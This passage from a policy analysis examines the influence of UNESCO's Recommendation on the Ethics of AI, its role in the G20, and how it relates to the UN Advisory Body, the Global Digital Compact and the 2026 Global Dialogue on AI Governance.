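The methodology includes a question on land and water. Data centres can use a lot of water for cooling, and a government that answers "no" has found a gap it could fill by making developers report their water use before they build. But the methodology cannot require this, and the government could instead publish the answer, mention sustainability in its next strategy and leave the law unchanged.

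Thailand was partway through the process when it hosted the forum. Azoulay said she was confident it would present "fascinating preliminary assessment results" there, but The Reporter Asia did not report those results. The Star quoted the prime minister on separate targets, including 90,000 AI professionals and more than US$15 billion for AI infrastructure.

The number of countries has grown steadily but not dramatically. GOV.SI counted around 50 in February 2024 and expected another 150 to join in the near future, which would have taken the total above UNESCO's membership. Sixteen months later, Azoulay put the number at just over 70, including seven of the ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group. Her figure covers countries that are applying the methodology and doesn't measure how many have finished or have changed a law as a result.

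Her figure for judges has a similar weakness, since a trained judge may never hear a case about AI. But judges' decisions bind companies and governments, and a judge who understands how an algorithm can discriminate can apply that knowledge under existing equality law, even before parliament passes an AI act.

### UNESCO's part in the G20

The Nation also reported from the Bangkok speech that UNESCO would be the "lead agency" in 2025 for the AI working group of the G20, a forum of major economies. The Reporter Asia wrote of "a leading role" in the group. Neither phrase appears in a direct quotation from Azoulay, so the exact claim may not be hers.

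UNESCO's earlier announcement was more cautious. UNESCO (2024) announced on 2 December 2024 that South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, had renewed UNESCO's status as a "privileged partner" and extended it to the finance ministers' agenda. In the statement ITEdgeNews reprinted, Azoulay named ethical AI as the common priority, and UNESCO said it "will support" the AI group.

South Africa's plan for the group, reproduced in *G20 Task Force 3* (Timcke, 2024), gave UNESCO several tasks but did not put it in charge. The plan lists UNESCO as one of four organisations backing the AI for Africa initiative and one of several helping to hold a workshop on ethical uses of AI.

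In the statement from the group's meeting on 30 September 2025, included in the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the chair thanks nine "Knowledge Partners", listing UNESCO first, ahead of the OECD and several UN bodies. UNESCO had written a toolkit on data governance and a brief on digital skills in the public sector, and had set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies that respect human rights. Its contribution was substantial, perhaps the largest of the nine, but "lead agency" overstates its position because South Africa led the group.

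UNESCO did much of the group's work, but the G20 did not adopt UNESCO's Recommendation as its standard. The chair's statement only acknowledges the Recommendation, alongside an International Telecommunication Union summit. On 22 November 2025, a week after Azoulay left office, G20 leaders welcomed the group's work and reaffirmed the G20's own AI principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The G20 had taken those principles from the OECD in 2019.

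Azoulay also claimed influence in the G7, according to The Nation, which gives no example. The Reporter Asia's version of the same passage names the UN General Assembly and the G20 instead.

### From voluntary principles to binding law

UNESCO's best reply to Marsh is that governments can turn the Recommendation's principles into laws that companies must obey. This reply is convincing only if some governments have done so.

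There is good evidence that the Recommendation has influenced national strategies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that Nigeria's AI strategy, published in September 2025, explicitly used it as a model, as did Kenya's and Ghana's 2025 strategies and a digital blueprint in Mauritius. In Bangkok, Azoulay also cited ASEAN's guidelines and the African Union's strategy as examples. However, a strategy sets out what a government intends and does not bind companies as a law does.

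There is much less evidence that the Recommendation has influenced laws. In *Governing AI*, a brief UNESCO published for members of parliament, Gutiérrez (2026) sorts AI legislation into nine approaches, from statements of principle to fines and criminal penalties. He writes that the Recommendation has influenced policy and regulation and that some bills reflect its principles. The only enacted law he connects to those principles is Peru's 2023 law, which lists principles such as privacy and ethical development.

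His other example, a bill in the Philippines, is a weak one. The bill's principles include "inclusive growth, sustainable development, and well-being" and "human-centred values and fairness". These are headings from the OECD's 2019 AI principles, so the drafters probably worked from the OECD's text.

Peru's law also shows that principles can do little alone. Gutiérrez explains that regulation based only on principles places no specific obligations on anyone and has no legal consequences for those who disregard it, so each company decides for itself how to adjust. A government could copy the Recommendation's values into a statute without placing any new limits on its companies. Gutiérrez also warns that broad and lax regulation can create a false sense of security, which is close to Marsh's complaint about voluntary pledges.

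The Recommendation seems to have had little influence on the strongest binding laws. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of high-impact systems. Gutiérrez describes both laws without tracing either to UNESCO. The European Commission proposed the EU law in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. Both texts condemn social scoring, but similar wording does not show that one influenced the other.

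Pressure can delay binding laws too. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies can still expect fines for breaching these duties after those dates, whereas the Kranj signatories face no such date.

UNESCO's reply is therefore right about how a voluntary text could come to restrain companies, but UNESCO has few results to show so far. The reply is most plausible for countries with no AI law, where officials need somewhere to start and a readiness assessment gives them a list of gaps. Gutiérrez notes that a country may begin with principles and add obligations later, and that the principles can then guide how regulators interpret those obligations. Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana have begun with principles, and any of their parliaments could next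 add obligations that a regulator can enforce.

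## UNESCO beside the UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Azoulay wanted governments to base their AI laws on a text they had agreed at UNESCO. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, began a second process at UN headquarters in New York, with largely the same governments and many of the same subjects. It has since produced an expert report, an agreement among UN members, a scientific panel and an annual meeting. UNESCO's role in it has varied a good deal between stages.

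### The Advisory Body

Guterres set up his High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. They included Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who had chaired the experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation, and Vilas Dhar and Zeng Yi, who both spoke at UNESCO's Global Forums.

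Under the terms of reference, the members had to "avoid duplication with existing forums and processes" and work through UN bodies already active in the field. But they were also invited to recommend the form and functions of a new international agency for AI.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. The report listed UNESCO with the EU, the G7, the G20 and the OECD among the efforts whose sense of urgency the body shared. It also proposed using two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to make different countries' AI rules work together. However, its review of gaps in existing governance covered nine initiatives, including the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and China's rules for AI services, and left out UNESCO's Recommendation without giving a reason. The omission is odd because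 UNESCO already performed some of the functions the report then proposed, such as sharing good practice and training officials.

UNESCO fared better in the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024. The report found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It described only "a couple of initiatives" from the UN as truly global in reach, and identified these as UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Nearly all of the 118 countries had adopted the Recommendation in 2021. These findings are the best support in the Advisory Body's work for Azoulay's claim that UNESCO was the natural forum.

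The members did not think this reach was enough. They wrote that many UN bodies touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively, because each has a specific mandate and deals with particular ministries. UNESCO usually deals with ministries of education, science and culture, so a culture minister can agree there to a paragraph on AI in hospitals or policing without having authority over either at home.

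The members also worried about overlap inside the UN. They drew on a UN system white paper from February 2024, for which the board of UN agency heads surveyed 57 UN bodies. The 44 that replied reported 50 documents on AI governance. The Advisory Body listed 29 that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding, and said UN bodies had mostly acted "without an overarching strategy". On ethics alone, its list includes the Recommendation and guidance from the World Health Organization and the UN children's fund, UNICEF.

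In a footnote on which UN bodies could contribute to future talks, the members suggested UNESCO for "ethics and governance capacity" and the UN's human rights office for human rights accountability. That split is awkward for Azoulay, whose case for AI rules rested on human rights. The members also thought UNESCO could lend staff to a new AI office, support a scientific panel and join talks on technical standards. But UNESCO does not appear in the text of the seven recommendations, where the only existing UN agency or commission named is the UN Commission on International Trade Law, as a possible starting point for work on data.

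### From seven recommendations to two new institutions

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI released its final report. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a slide presentation by the body with the same title as its two reports, shows which of the body's ideas governments took up. The table adds later events up to July 2026.

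| Recommendation of the Advisory Body | What followed |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Promised in the Compact; created in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Promised in the Compact; created in August 2025 as a yearly meeting |
| AI standards exchange | A call in the Compact for standards organisations to cooperate |
| Capacity development network | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
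| Global fund for AI | A request in the Compact for voluntary financing options; Guterres said in July 2026 that he would soon submit proposals for a fund |
| Global AI data framework | General references to data governance in the Compact |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request in the Compact for a wider office on digital cooperation; the UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

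In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states committed to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The paragraph does not name UNESCO. The Panel is to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives", which leaves room for UNESCO's work but gives UNESCO no particular role.

The New York process has one clear advantage over UNESCO's: the United States belongs to the UN but is leaving UNESCO.

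Guterres promoted the Compact at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, he said that the UN's forum complements "existing mechanisms" and named the OECD's AI principles, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI, the African Union, the EU, ASEAN and the Council of Europe. He did not mention UNESCO, although it is based in Paris and was holding its own events around the summit.

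Guterres's list named organisations outside the UN, which would explain why it omits UNESCO, a part of the UN system. His description of the Compact as "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI" is harder to explain, because UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted the Recommendation almost three years earlier. Governance is one of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas, so Guterres could not easily set it aside as a document about ethics.

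The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years and write one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN employees, including UNESCO's staff, cannot be members. The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Both institutions deal only with civilian AI.

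The General Assembly gave the Dialogue an agenda much like the Recommendation's, including human rights, transparency, human oversight and the "ethical, cultural, linguistic" effects of AI. The resolution names neither UNESCO nor the Recommendation, but it does name ITU's AI for Good summit, alongside which the first Dialogue would meet. Two months earlier in Bangkok, according to The Reporter Asia, Azoulay had claimed influence in the General Assembly. The resolution does not support her claim, but it is not strong evidence against it, because it is mostly about procedure and cites no organisation's ethical standard.

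UNESCO could contribute indirectly through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which it leads with ITU and which UN bodies use to coordinate their work. The General Assembly asked Guterres to support the Panel and the Dialogue with the group's help.

### Geneva and El-Enany

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, almost eight months after El-Enany succeeded Azoulay. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

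UNESCO's role there was larger than the resolution required. Together with ITU, it coordinated the secretariat that prepared the meeting. The other members, according to the United Nations (2026), were Guterres's office and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the agency was also using the working group to bring in expertise from across the UN. Guterres thanked both agencies in his opening speech and, unlike in Paris, named UNESCO among the UN bodies that had worked on AI for years.

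El-Enany's speech in UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is the clearest statement of how UNESCO now sees its position. He said the Recommendation provided "a common normative foundation" and called it the world's first global standard in the field. He added that norms alone were not enough, and that UNESCO was working with more than 80 countries on their laws, institutions and skills. He presented UNESCO as a partner, saying no single institution could meet the challenge and calling for a "one UN approach".

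The first two points continue Azoulay's case. The third is more modest than her 2018 description of UNESCO as a universal forum. By 2026 the UN had a larger forum for AI, and El-Enany spoke there as one of its organisers.

His figures are higher than Azoulay's but, like hers, count people reached, not results. He said that more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff in 192 countries had benefited from UNESCO-supported training and tools. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* reports that more than 17,000 people have taken part in consultations for the readiness assessment, and that UNESCO expected to release an updated version in 2026.

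El-Enany's most important announcement was that UNESCO was starting "a collective reflection" on a new global normative instrument to protect children and young people in the age of AI. He did not say whether it would be binding. A convention would go further than anything Azoulay obtained on AI, but UNESCO has only begun to consider a new instrument.

At the same session, Guterres called for companies to sign an AI Child Safety Pledge. They would commit to child-specific testing and independent oversight before releasing any system that children can use. They would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a real person. The two plans could complement each other, since companies can sign a pledge quickly while governments need years to negotiate an instrument. But UNICEF already has guidance on AI for children, so companies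 and governments may soon have three UN texts to compare.

### Division of labour or duplication

These events can be read as a division of labour in which the UN in New York brings governments together, while UNESCO supplies the norms and helps countries apply them. The mandates support this reading. The Panel cannot prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion whose main product is a summary by its two co-chairs. Under the resolution, neither has the task of helping a ministry draft a law. The Advisory Body described how the parts might work together, with a country using UNESCO's readiness assessment to find its gaps and the new capacity network helping to fill them.

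Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, likewise called existing efforts on AI "very, very fragmented" and wanted a "Dialogue of the dialogues", according to eTrade for all. In their summary, excerpted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs called for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". The Global Network Initiative reported that UNESCO also took part in a side event on human rights in Geneva, where the discussion drew on lessons from applying the Recommendation.

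The other reading is that the newer UN process is overtaking UNESCO's older one. The strongest evidence comes from their meetings. A year after UNESCO's forum in Bangkok, the Dialogue drew almost twice as many countries and ministers to discuss many of the same subjects. ITU calls the Dialogue the first platform "under a United Nations General Assembly mandate" for governments and others to discuss AI governance. The claim to be first depends on that mandate, because UNESCO had been holding its Global Forum since 2022. The Advisory Body suggested using that forum for extra discussions but still concluded that the UN had no mandated dialogue that reliably included everyone. A small country that can afford to send a delegation to only one AI meeting a year now has good reason to choose the Dialogue.

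UNESCO is also losing its coordinating role. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, said in Geneva that his office would take over for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The change may have more to do with location than with UNESCO's standing, since ITU is giving up the same role and Gill's office is in New York. Gill said he would keep working with both agencies.

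The second reading is therefore right about convening, where the Dialogue is already larger than the Global Forum. It is much weaker on practical help, because UNESCO has worked with individual governments for years, while the UN's capacity network is still recruiting members.

Norms are the hardest part to judge because the amount of overlap depends on the subject. According to UN Geneva, the Scientific Panel warned in June 2026 of a possible AI catastrophe, caused either by people misusing the technology or by the technology itself. In Geneva, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems (the most capable ones) and common methods of testing them. The Recommendation contains no such baselines, so new rules on this subject would fill a gap. New rules on human rights would repeat much more of the Recommendation. Guterres said that in high-stakes decisions "machines can inform,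 but humans must decide – and answer", which is very close to the Recommendation's principle of human oversight.

Governments will have to deal with this overlap in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult them and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Nearly all governments have adopted the Recommendation, but the resolution does not require anyone to start from it, so UNESCO will have to persuade them to use it.
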